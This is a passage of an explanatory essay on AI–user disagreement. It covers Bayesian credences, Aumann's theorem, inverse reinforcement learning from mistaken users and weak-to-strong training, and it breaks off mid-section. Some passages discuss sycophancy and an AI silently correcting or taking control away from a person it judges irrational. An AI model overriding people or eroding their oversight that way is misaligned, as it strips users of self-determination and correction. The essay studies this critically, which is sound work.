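# Whether an AI system may rationally hold beliefs that differ from its user's

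## What it means for an AI and its user to disagree

An AI system and its user often have different evidence. The system may have read a sensor, a medical database or a few million web pages that she has never seen, while she may know what happened in her street this morning. So they will sometimes give different answers to the same factual question even though neither has reasoned badly. Economists and philosophers studied this situation among people long before chatbots, mostly with Bayesian probability theory, which represents a belief as a number between 0 and 1 and specifies how evidence should change that number. Much of what they found applies to an AI and its user, but some of it doesn't, because nobody can be sure that a language model follows the Bayesian rules, and it is not straightforward to determine what a language model believes.

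### Beliefs and values

A belief is about what is true, and a value is about what someone wants. Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether to pay for a fan that removes radon, a radioactive gas that raises the risk of lung cancer, from her basement. The AI could easily be right about whether her basement has a high level of radon while she is wrong. But how much money she would give up to lower the risk depends on what she wants. It is hard to see what it would mean for the AI to know better about that, at least when the money and the health risk are her own.

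Most accounts of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what the people they serve want, require an AI to share its user's goals but not her factual beliefs. An AI that had to share all her beliefs would tell her that her basement was fine whenever she already thought so, which would make it useless to her. An AI's beliefs still have to match the evidence, and its user's opinion matters only so far as it is evidence too. An AI that wanted to keep her family safe but believed, without evidence, that their house was about to collapse could do a lot of damage despite its good goals.

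### What a language model's belief could be

A language model's answers can change with the wording of the question, which makes it hard to say what the model believes. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far models defer to their users, defines a model's "beliefs" as the probabilities it gives when asked for them, without assuming that they match anything inside the model. These probabilities are easy to measure, but one given in reply to a single prompt might have no bearing on what the model does next.

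Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models act as though they have beliefs. They start from the philosophical view that a system has a belief if assuming that it does, and that it acts rationally, predicts its actions well enough. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the game Werewolf who might be the hidden werewolf, and pairs of conditions from social science experiments. They made 16 requests about each case, some for a probability and most for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds. They then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number per case, the degree of belief, had to account for all 16 outputs.

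If a model's outputs are consistent, an observer can infer a probability from some of them and use it to predict the rest. This worked well for the most capable models, with predictions that put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, asking once for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers. Weak models did much worse. Their answers also shifted with the framing, and they often needed a higher probability before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet.

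That is decent evidence that a strong model's stated probability means something, though only for one-off decisions about a yes-or-no unknown. It is less clear whether the belief belongs to the model or only to a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several separate times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation within a case came from differences between those stretches. So "the AI is at 50%" may be true of one conversation and false of another with the same model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, which makes it hard to tell a changed belief from an acted one.

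*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence as a precondition for comparing a model's beliefs with the correct ones, because a model that gives an event a higher probability of happening by June than by December has no single set of beliefs to compare. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, across five families of models that had only been pre-trained, the larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities more consistently with the theorem.

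A workable definition of a model's "belief" is a probability that it gives and that stays consistent with its answers when the question is reworded or asks for a decision instead of a number. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the model believes anything, but the arguments below require only the workable definition.

### One detector reading

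Before anyone takes a measurement, the woman in the basement example thinks there is a 5% chance that radon is high. This is her credence, or degree of belief, and also her prior, because she holds it before the evidence comes in. The AI starts from 5% too, but it can read a detector downstairs, which has fired. The detector fires 95% of the time when radon is high and 5% of the time when it is not.

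Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds. A credence of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 95/5, or 19. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives 19 to 19, or even odds, so the AI's posterior (its credence after the evidence) is 50%. People often expect something nearer 95%. Out of 2,000 houses like hers, 100 have high radon, and the detector fires in 95 of those and in 95 of the other 1,900, so half of its alarms are false.

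The woman gives high radon a probability of 5%, the AI gives it 50%, and neither has made a mistake. When the AI tells her about the reading, she moves to 50% too. A second user, who started at 1%, does the same calculation from odds of 1 to 99 and gets 19 to 99, or about 16%. This user now has the same evidence as the AI but still gives high radon about a third of the probability the AI does.

Sharing evidence resolves disagreements that come from having different evidence. Disagreements that come from different priors may remain, but they shrink as more evidence comes in. If the detector fires repeatedly and each firing is independent of the last, which is a generous assumption for one detector in one basement, the credences change as follows.

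| Detector has fired | Started at 5% | Started at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| once | 50% | 16% |
| twice | 95% | 78% |
| three times | 99.7% | 98.6% |

One user's odds are always 5.2 times the other's. Measured in percentages, the difference between them matters a great deal after one reading but stops mattering by the third firing.

Calibration is a way to check credences against the world. Someone is calibrated if, for example, the claims to which she gives 70% turn out true about 70% of the time. Suppose the 2,000 houses are real. A user who says 5% for each house is calibrated, since 100 of them have high radon. The AI says 50% for the 190 houses where the detector fired, and 95 of those have high radon. It says about 0.28% for the other 1,810, and 5 of those do. Both are calibrated, yet they disagree about every house, so calibration alone doesn't show which of two parties to listen to.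 The AI's advantage is that its credences distinguish the houses more likely to have high radon from the rest. Calibration does count against the user who said 1%, since 5% of the houses have high radon.

This assumes that everyone agrees on how reliable the detector is. Suppose the first user thinks it goes off half the time in a damp basement with no radon, and hers is damp. Then the likelihood ratio is 95/50, or 1.9, and the same alarm raises her probability of radon from 5% to only 9%. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, a forum post, quotes a starker case from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. A man announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. Two viewers both begin 90% sure that the drug is safe. One believes the man is honest and thinks there is a 1% chance he would say this about a safe drug; the other believes he is a troublemaker and puts the chance at 99%. After the broadcast, the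 viewer who trusts him is 8% sure that the drug is safe, and the other is still 90% sure.

The same evidence can push two good reasoners in opposite directions. In *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp give the example of a job candidate who scores 50 on a test. One manager knows that the maximum is 60 and thinks better of her, while another assumes the score is a percentage and thinks worse of her. Jern and colleagues also prove that, for a yes-or-no claim, people who agree on how probable the evidence is under each answer can never move in opposite directions, however different their priors.

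### What a user should expect before she asks

Before the first user hears the AI's credence, she can calculate its expected value, provided she knows that the AI has a detector and shares her prior. She gives a 9.5% chance that the detector fired, which would put the AI at 50%, and a 90.5% chance that it didn't fire, which would put the AI at 0.28%. The average is 0.095 × 0.5 + 0.905 × 0.0028, or 0.05. So she should expect the AI's credence to average 5%, the same as her own, even though she knows that its actual credence differs from hers.

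When two parties share a prior, the less informed one cannot expect the other's estimate to be higher or lower than her own on average. If she could foresee that better information would on average push her estimate up, she would already have reason to raise it. A user who starts at 1% when the AI starts at 5% can predict the direction of their disagreement. She gives a 5.9% chance that the detector fired, so she expects the AI's estimate to average about 3.2%, and she puts the difference down to its having started too high.

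*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, shows how much this differs from ordinary argument. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice, having heard him, says 90%. If the two are Bayesians with the same prior, she should expect his estimate to move to 90% on average, because hers already takes his into account. Most people would guess that she should expect to move him only to 10 or 15%. Language models also seem to fall short of the Bayesian standard. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues showed in 2024 that modern models violate the rule that expected future credence should equal present credence, at least in controlled synthetic tests.

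### Aumann's theorem

Now suppose the AI says "50%" and doesn't mention the detector. If the first user knows the AI's prior and what it can read, she can infer from the number alone that the detector fired, and she moves to 50%. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves a general result of this kind: if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have quite different information and never learn what the other's information was.

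Common knowledge is a strong condition. Both must know the two numbers, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

The proof builds a set of possibilities, S, starting with the true one. It adds every possibility that she can't rule out, then every possibility that he couldn't rule out if one of those were true, and keeps alternating until S stops growing. S then consists of whole blocks of her information, where a block is a set of possibilities she can't tell apart. If her credence is common knowledge, it must be the same in every block of S. The probability that the shared prior gives to the event within S is an average of her credences across these blocks, so it equals her credence. The same reasoning applies to his credence, so the two credences are equal.

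Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree, as a four-state example from Aumann shows. Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that it is a 1 or a 4. Anna learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Anna's credence in the claim is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence. But for all Ben knows the card is the 3, in which case Anna would be unsure whether his credence was 1/3 or 1. Once Ben says "1/3" aloud, it is common knowledge that the card isn't the 4. When Anna then repeats "1/2", Ben learns that the card isn't the 3 either, because her credence would then have dropped to zero. He moves to 1/2 and they agree.

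A single exchange of credences can also carry too little information to settle a disagreement. In another of Aumann's examples, two people privately toss a coin of unknown bias, and they initially consider all biases equally likely. If each tosses once, and one gets a head and the other a tail, they report credences of 2/3 and 1/3 that the next toss will be heads, infer each other's result, and agree on 1/2. But three heads and a tail also give 2/3. Someone who hears "2/3" without knowing the number of tosses can't tell how much weight to give it, so the exchange has to continue. Similarly, a user who hears "67%" from a chatbot can't tell how much evidence it is based on.

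Aaronson showed that two people who share a prior and keep announcing their current estimates will come within ε of each other, with probability 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Agreeing to within ten percentage points nine times in ten would take on the order of a thousand messages, leaving aside a constant factor, which is too many for an ordinary conversation. But because the number doesn't depend on how much either person knows, the result rules out the explanation that honest people disagree only because they lack the time to tell each other everything.

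### Should an AI and its user have the same prior?

That leaves the common prior as the obvious assumption to doubt. Aumann credits the economist John Harsanyi with the argument for it, which is that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, retells a bolder argument by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. If two people's priors differ, something caused the difference, perhaps their schooling. On that supposition they agreed before they went to school, so their schooling can be counted as information each received later. The same reasoning applies to any earlier influence, and finally to birth itself, since being you and not the other person is one more fact you found out. If so, it is hard to see what entitles you to favour a prior because it is yours.

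Aaronson has taken both sides on the common prior. In the 2015 talk he thinks people should ask themselves whether they would still defend an opinion if they had been born as someone else. In the earlier paper he rejects the common prior outright. One of his reasons is that shared human genes can't determine it, because a prior about everything must also cover the chance of turning out to be a five-legged extraterrestrial, who would then need the same prior. He concludes that nothing in the physical world could determine it. A language model is about the closest existing thing to that extraterrestrial, since it and its user have no common ancestor. The two must still share a prior if Cowen and Hanson are right, but not if Aaronson is, though he denies that all priors are equally good.

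The dispute over priors matters less than it seems to for many practical questions. There are surveys of radon, for example. If one in twenty houses like the user's has a high level, then 5% is a better starting point than 1%, and a user who started at 1% should move toward 5% on seeing the survey. In that case, the difference in priors came from a difference in earlier evidence. No such survey exists for whether there will be useful quantum computers by 2050, so the dispute has real consequences there.

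Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* challenges Aumann's theorem even when the common prior is granted. Aumann's proof also assumes that it is common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. His statement of the theorem mentions none of these assumptions. Lederman weakens them one at a time, and for each he constructs a case in which two people share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's credences, yet disagree.

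In his simplest case, two agents consider whether a number from 1 to 6 is even. Evens learns which pair the number is in (1–2, 3–4 or 5–6) and always gives a probability of 1/2 that it is even. Odds learns whether the number is in 1–3 or 4–6. If it is in 1–3, Odds has the same prior as Evens, with all six numbers equally likely, and gives a probability of 1/3. If it is in 4–6, Odds has a different prior, which favours 5 just enough to make the probability 1/3 again. So both agents always know that Evens is at 1/2 and Odds is at 1/3. If the number is 1, they have the same prior. But Odds can't rule out 3, and if the number were 3, Evens couldn't rule out 4, where their priors differ. So the shared prior is not common knowledge, and the theorem does not apply.

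In another case, an agent called Diotima updates perfectly in her actual situation but would have updated badly in others. That is enough to leave her credence at 1/2 and her partner's at 1/3 permanently. Lederman concedes that the finite examples feel artificial. They feel less artificial when applied to an AI, because no user can be sure that a model would update correctly in every situation it might have been in, and the tests of language models suggest that it wouldn't.

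A rough version of the problem fits in the basement. The first user is 80% sure that the AI is reading the detector properly and gives 20% to its saying "50%" about any basement at all. It says "50%". Bayes' rule takes her to only 17%, and it also takes her to 72% that the AI is broken. She has updated correctly on what she heard and the AI may have done everything right, yet they remain far apart. Seeing the detector for herself would bring her to 50% at once. When a user has doubts about the AI, then, its evidence does much more than its opinion. (There are also conditions under which she should rely on its opinion without any common prior, total trust being one.)

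### Where a disagreement can come from

When an AI and its user give different answers, the first thing to check is whether one has evidence the other lacks. This is probably the most common source of disagreement and the most harmless, since whoever has the evidence can share it.

If the gap remains after that, the priors may differ, including priors about whether to trust a detector or a broadcaster. One can check by asking both what they would have said before the reading came in. This is harder with a language model, because the reading may influence its answer if the conversation already contains it, and in a fresh conversation the model may reason to a different number.

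The AI or its user may also have made a mistake. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of systematic biases. In the radon case, the likely mistake is to hear that the detector is right 95% of the time, forget how rare high radon is, and conclude that the chance of high radon is 95%. Users do this, and models can too. A model also makes a mistake, known as sycophancy, when it moves further towards the user's number than her evidence justifies, even though this looks like agreement.

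A user and an AI can also mistake a difference of value for a difference of fact. Suppose both think there is a 16% chance that her basement has high radon, but she says the basement isn't dangerous and the AI says it is. If missing high radon is r times as bad as paying for a fan she didn't need, the fan is worth buying once the probability passes 1/(r + 1). She thinks missing it is twice as bad, so she would act at 33%. The AI has assumed it is nine times as bad, so it would act at 10%. They agree about the radon, so another reading won't help unless it happens to push them both above 33% or below 10%. The AI can get to the disagreement directly by asking her how much worse one mistake would be than the other, and it should accept her answer to that question.

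## Learning from people with false beliefs: the Lunar Lander experiment

An AI that can talk to its user can ask what she wants and what she believes. But often it can only observe her actions, which depend on both. Suppose a woman walks across town to a noodle shop, not knowing that it closed last week. A robot has a record of her walk and has to take her to lunch tomorrow.

Suppose a person walks past several open restaurants to a noodle shop that is closed. An AI system trained to imitate her will take her to the closed shop. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a person's goal from her behaviour and then plans its own way to reach it. The usual version assumes that she is well informed, so it concludes that she likes closed shops and may take her to a nearer one. A learner that also considers what she might have believed concludes that she wanted noodles and thought the shop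 was open, so it takes her to a noodle shop that is open.

A robot that recognizes her false belief disagrees with her about a fact and is more useful as a result. But her walk could be explained equally well by a false belief or an unusual preference, and the robot has to favor the first explanation.

False beliefs also matter when systems learn preferences from real-world behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps model that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. A traveller who avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is shut looks the same in trip data as one who dislikes the bridge.

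### A walker who may not know the shop is closed

The noodle shop example comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). A walker on a small map takes a roundabout route past a Noodle Shop, which is closed, and ends up at a Vegetarian Cafe. The paper's program describes a walker by how much she likes each place, how likely she thinks each is to be open, how random her choices are, and how heavily she discounts pleasures she has to wait for. It then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of these make the route probable.

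A walker would take this route if she wanted noodles and was confident that the shop was open. She would also take it if she wanted the cafe all along but knew she would give in to temptation at the doughnut shop on the direct route. The program gives each explanation a probability. When Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same route, their main explanations matched the program's, and false beliefs ranked above avoiding temptation.

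Agreement with human judges was also the test of success, and Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the field needed a better test. If people misread each other, a program that passes the current one will misread them in the same way.

### Inferring the physics a player has in mind

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) deals with people who are wrong about how things move, rather than about a single fact such as whether a shop is open. It proposes that someone who steers badly may be steering well for a world with different physics. For example, a driver who skids on ice may have braked correctly for a dry road.

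The experimenters give the user tasks whose goals they know and record her actions. They then search for the laws of motion under which those actions would have been nearly optimal. On a new task whose goal the system hasn't been given, the system uses those laws to work out where she expects each button press to take her. It then replaces her action with the one that would take her there under the real laws.

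To connect actions with beliefs, Reddy and colleagues use a standard formula for the probability π that she takes action a in situation s:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. Q(s, a), the soft Q-function, is how good she expects action a to turn out, counting everything that follows. If she has two options and expects one to be better by 2, she takes it 88% of the time, so the formula leaves room for slips. Q in turn satisfies

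Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

R is the reward for getting from s to the next situation s′, γ is a discount on the future, and V(s) is the overall value of being in situation s. E is an average over the possible next situations, weighted by the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that she gives them. T contains all her beliefs about physics. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning sets T to the true physics and searches for the R that makes her actions most probable. Reddy and colleagues set the tasks, so they know R and search for T instead.

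One task isn't enough to infer what she thinks the buttons do. If she only ever has to reach one flag, we could explain anything she presses by supposing she thinks every button leads there. That explanation fails once there are flags in several places, because she can't think that the same button, pressed in the same spot, leads to all of them.

The last step is the correction. When she takes action b, the system takes the action a that minimises

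D( T(s′ | s, b) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. So the system picks the action whose real results are closest to those she expects from her own action. It can do this without knowing which flag she is heading for.

Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. One simulated user moved around a grid of 49 squares using four buttons, but it was wrong about what the buttons did. Pressing "left", for example, might move it down. It chose buttons that would have worked if its beliefs were true, so it moved the wrong way in the real grid. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed the user knew what the buttons did, learned the wrong goals from these moves. Reddy and colleagues then used tasks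 with known goals to recover the user's mistaken button map. When they ran the same algorithm with that map, it learned accurate goals. A rival method that estimated goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

Another simulated user had no notion of inertia and expected an object to stop as soon as it stopped pushing, so it kept overshooting and swinging back. The algorithm correctly recovered this belief too. These tests check whether the method works when its assumptions hold, since the simulated users were built to act near-optimally and people might not.

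### Twelve players

Lunar Lander is a simple computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people practised briefly and then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The order varied between players so that practice wouldn't favour either condition.

Without help, players often crashed. According to Reddy and colleagues, they appeared to play as though gravity were weaker than it was. The physics of a slower game, with smaller forces, best explained their button presses. The system then converted each press into an action meant to have the same effect in the real game.

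Assisted players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. The test statistics were F(1,11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, both with p < 0.0001, which means that the average improvement was more than ten times its standard error. Players also went from 18 actions a minute to 84, and the quick switching between thrusters helped them keep the lander stable. They rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7:

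| Statement | Without help | With help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All the changes were statistically significant except the one in "My actions were carried out." Even with help, players on average disagreed that they had avoided crashing, so the assistance only improved their flying from very bad to mediocre.

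This is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs about gravity. Someone who knows the physics perfectly but can't react in time will also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might know the real rules and still plan with simpler ones because the real ones take too much computation. The fitted physics was also the same from player to player, as one would expect if the game is too fast for people. And the assistance cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which might help any player. The study compared assisted play only with unassisted play, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from modelling beliefs and how much from slowing the lander.

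A player may steer badly because she underestimates gravity or because she reacts slowly. The difference may not matter for a system that only corrects her steering, but it matters a lot for one meant to teach her. Telling her that gravity is stronger than she thinks won't help if she already knows that and reacts slowly.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate beliefs from goals

Reddy and colleagues could infer beliefs because they knew the goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer who knows neither a person's beliefs nor her goals can't recover them from her behaviour, however much of it he sees. They describe a person by a goal R and a "planner" p, which turns the goal into behaviour and contains all her false beliefs, biases and limitations. The observer sees only the result, p(R).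 For any behaviour and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour. The proof is to choose the planner that produces the behaviour whatever the goal is.

A woman's walk to the noodle shop is consistent with her wanting noodles and thinking the shop is open. It is also consistent with her having no goals and just happening to walk that way, or with her hating noodles, thinking the shop is open, and always doing the opposite of what would serve her. Watching more of her walks won't show which explanation is right, because each one can account for every walk she takes.

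Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't rule out the last two accounts, silly as they seem, by choosing the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. The account on which she has no goals and simply does what she does is about as short as an account of her behaviour can be. The sensible account is longer because it has to describe human error in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. The account on which she wants the opposite and does everything backwards is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

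The claim that the sensible account is longer is a conjecture, but the rest is close to a proof, given a reasonable programming language. An AI in this position also has no safe choice, because whatever it does, there is some goal it can't rule out under which its choice is at least half as bad as the worst one available.

People regularly infer each other's goals and mistakes, though, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what people tend to want and what counts as a reasonable plan. An AI would need such assumptions too.

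### Assumptions that make the inference possible

Later work gives a clearer idea of which assumptions are enough. Rawat and Rust approach the problem by counting unknowns. In a world like the 49-square grid, a record of how often a person makes each move from each square contains 147 independent numbers. Describing her beliefs about where each move might lead takes more than 9,000, not counting her goals.

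Inferring people's beliefs from their behavior is easiest when their goal is known. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis servers, who can be presumed to want to win the game. Researchers can then infer from where a server aims what she believes about her chances with each kind of serve, as long as those beliefs have a fairly simple form. In the Lunar Lander study, the landing sites are the known goals.

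Economists more often assume that people's beliefs are true and infer their goals. That assumption led to the mistaken conclusion that the woman likes closed shops, but an experimenter can make the assumption reasonable by telling people the facts. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) gave 267 people 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, with the odds on the screen. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted people's choices in 13 new pairs. It was right 74% of the time using only their earlier choices, and 71% using descriptions they had written of their own preferences. Two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy it got from the descriptions. So when people know the facts, their choices may show what they want slightly better than their own descriptions do. But the score rewards imitation, because it counts predicting a choice the person would regret as a success.

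Another approach is to assume that one action has a known value in every situation, for example that doing nothing is worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the inferred goals will be wrong too, even though they reproduce the person's past behaviour perfectly. The error shows up when the environment changes, which is when a robot needs the correct goals, because until then it could have copied her behaviour.

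Choices between bets can also separate beliefs from tastes. Suppose the woman can choose between two bets, one that wins her a free bowl of noodles if the shop turns out to be open and one that wins her the same bowl if a fair coin lands heads. If she picks the shop, she thinks it more than 50% likely to be open, however much she likes noodles. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates a general result of this kind, proved by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage's result requires, among other things, that an outcome be worth the same to her whatever the state of the world. If the noodles would taste better to her because her favourite shop had survived, the bet no longer measures her credence alone. The paper doesn't assume this condition when its own system learns from choices.

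*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that it is easier to learn how someone trades off two kinds of mistake when her decisions are more uncertain. For example, if a woman buys a radon fan when high radon is 99% likely and declines one when it is 1% likely, she could have almost any view of how the two mistakes compare. If she buys at 40% and declines at 30%, she must think that missing high radon is between 1.5 and 2.3 times as bad as paying for a fan she didn't need. To infer this, the observer has to know which probabilities she had in mind.

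Most of these methods also assume that she has stopped learning. Reddy and colleagues treated their players' idea of the physics as fixed, which may be reasonable after some practice but is less so for a beginner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If the observer knows only that her choices improve over time, so that her average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero, he can learn her favourite by guessing each time that it is whatever she chose last. But no method guarantees that he will learn how much she likes everything else unless he makes a stronger assumption, for example that she follows the exponential choice formula above and that her estimates of what she likes converge on the truth.

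None of these remedies refutes Armstrong and Mindermann, since each adds something that behaviour doesn't supply. But most of the additions are modest, such as supposing that a tennis player wants to win or that someone walking to a noodle shop at noon wants noodles. The risk is in less obvious cases, such as Evans and colleagues' example of a person who smokes every day and wishes she didn't. A system that predicts her next cigarette perfectly may still be wrong about what she values, and so may one that infers she doesn't "really" want to smoke.

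### Correcting someone without telling her

The Lunar Lander system replaced the player's button presses with other actions. There is a good case that this respected her, because she pressed the buttons to get somewhere, the system got her there, and she agreed much more strongly that her intended actions were carried out. The system also had no time to discuss the changes with her while the spacecraft was falling.

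However, the correction did not fix her mistake, whatever it was. Her agreement that she intuitively understood the physics rose from 4.58 to 6.00, probably because the system made the game behave more as she expected. If she later flies without the system, she will presumably crash as often as before, and it may surprise her more. Reddy and colleagues mention that Anna Rafferty and others used the same kind of inference to identify students' misconceptions from what they did in educational games, then wrote personalised hints based on those misconceptions. This is slower, but the student ends up with a true belief.

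Armstrong and Mindermann show how badly silent correction could go in a more capable system. In an appendix, they define an AI as overriding a person's goals when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those goals very poorly. This definition covers manipulative advertising, but because it has no neutral baseline, it also covers an AI that merely fails to make her perfectly rational. They conclude that a robot that served her goals as well as possible would take control away from her whenever she was irrational. They add that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination, which is what most people would object to losing.

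Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant to a boundedly rational person will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants. Asking her to choose the system that understands her best is a less reliable protection. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, people decided whether the AI that saw their choices or the AI that read their description should act for them, and they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

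When there is time, telling the woman the relevant fact is usually better than silently correcting her course, and it doesn't require her to judge the AI. She has time to hear that the noodle shop has closed. The news corrects her belief without changing her goal, so her reaction helps show why she was walking there. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that she wants noodles and otherwise thinks she has some other business there, perhaps meeting a friend outside. If she wants noodles, there is a 90% chance that she will turn towards another noodle shop when she hears the news. If she doesn't, the chance is 10%. If she turns, the robot should be 97% sure that she wants noodles. If she keeps walking, it should be only 31% sure, and quietly steering her to another noodle shop would probably have kept her from her other business.

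## Training a model on answers from a weaker supervisor

A robot can tell the woman that her noodle shop has closed only if its training hasn't taught it to agree with her. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to explain a person's mistakes, but developers usually train language models as though people's answers were right. They give a model questions with human answers, or pairs of replies marked with the one a person preferred, and adjust the model whenever its output differs from the human answer or preference. If people keep making the same mistake, a model that learns everything in these data will make it too.

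Whether an AI system may disagree with its user matters most when the system knows more than people do. Nobody will read a million lines of code that a model has written, so a person's opinion that the code is safe may be worth less than the model's. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when a model is trained on answers from a source that knows less than it does. They had no models far more capable than people, so they used small models to supervise large ones.

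### A small model teaches a large one

Burns and colleagues took a small language model that had already learned from a large body of text and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on correct answers. This weak supervisor then answered new questions, and they fine-tuned a much larger model, the strong student, on those answers, including the mistakes. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done with a perfect supervisor.

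Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. The performance gap recovered is

(75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75

A student that is no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1. In this example, a student that scores 1 would still be wrong a fifth of the time.

The models came from the same family as GPT-4, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. On 22 language tasks, such as classifying sentiment, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was much smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when the two models were close in size.

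The worst results came from predicting which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap there and almost never more than 20%. This was the most relevant of the three kinds of task because developers train chatbots with reward models that make this prediction.

A student model can outperform its teacher if it already has the knowledge the task requires. Suppose a child sorts film reviews into two piles and puts a third of them in the wrong one. An adult who looks through the piles will soon guess that the child was trying to separate good reviews from bad ones, and will then do it better. Burns and colleagues explain their students' results in the same way: a large model has already learned a lot about reviews, so it needs the labels only to work out what the task is.

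### How much of the error the student copies

The adult could also learn to sort the way the child does. Counting how often a student agrees with its supervisor is one way to check for this. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor gets 60 right, and a student that gets 75 right agrees with the supervisor on 75. Then both must be right on 55 questions and both wrong on 20. So the student has corrected 20 of the supervisor's 40 errors, copied the other 20, and added 5 of its own.

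Burns and colleagues found that the student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have copied some errors. Longer training could make this worse. When the two models were far apart in size, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. They note that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit the supervisor's labels should reproduce the supervisor exactly and recover none of the gap.

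Larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have trouble fitting the errors of a smaller one. If so, a large student disagrees with its supervisor partly because it imitates the supervisor poorly, and a better imitator might perform worse.

To reduce the copying, they added a term to the training objective that lets the student contradict its labels. They call it an auxiliary confidence loss. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, write the combined loss as

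β · CE(supervisor's label, student's answer) + (1 − β) · CE(student's own best guess, student's answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The student's best guess is its current answer rounded to yes or no, and β sets how much weight the supervisor gets. Adding the two terms is the same as training towards a blend of the two targets. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 60% and the student gives it 10%. The student's best guess is then "no", which counts as a 0% probability of "yes". Ordinary training pulls the student towards 60%, which would change its answer to "yes". With β at one half, the target is 30%, so the student's probability rises a little but its answer stays "no".

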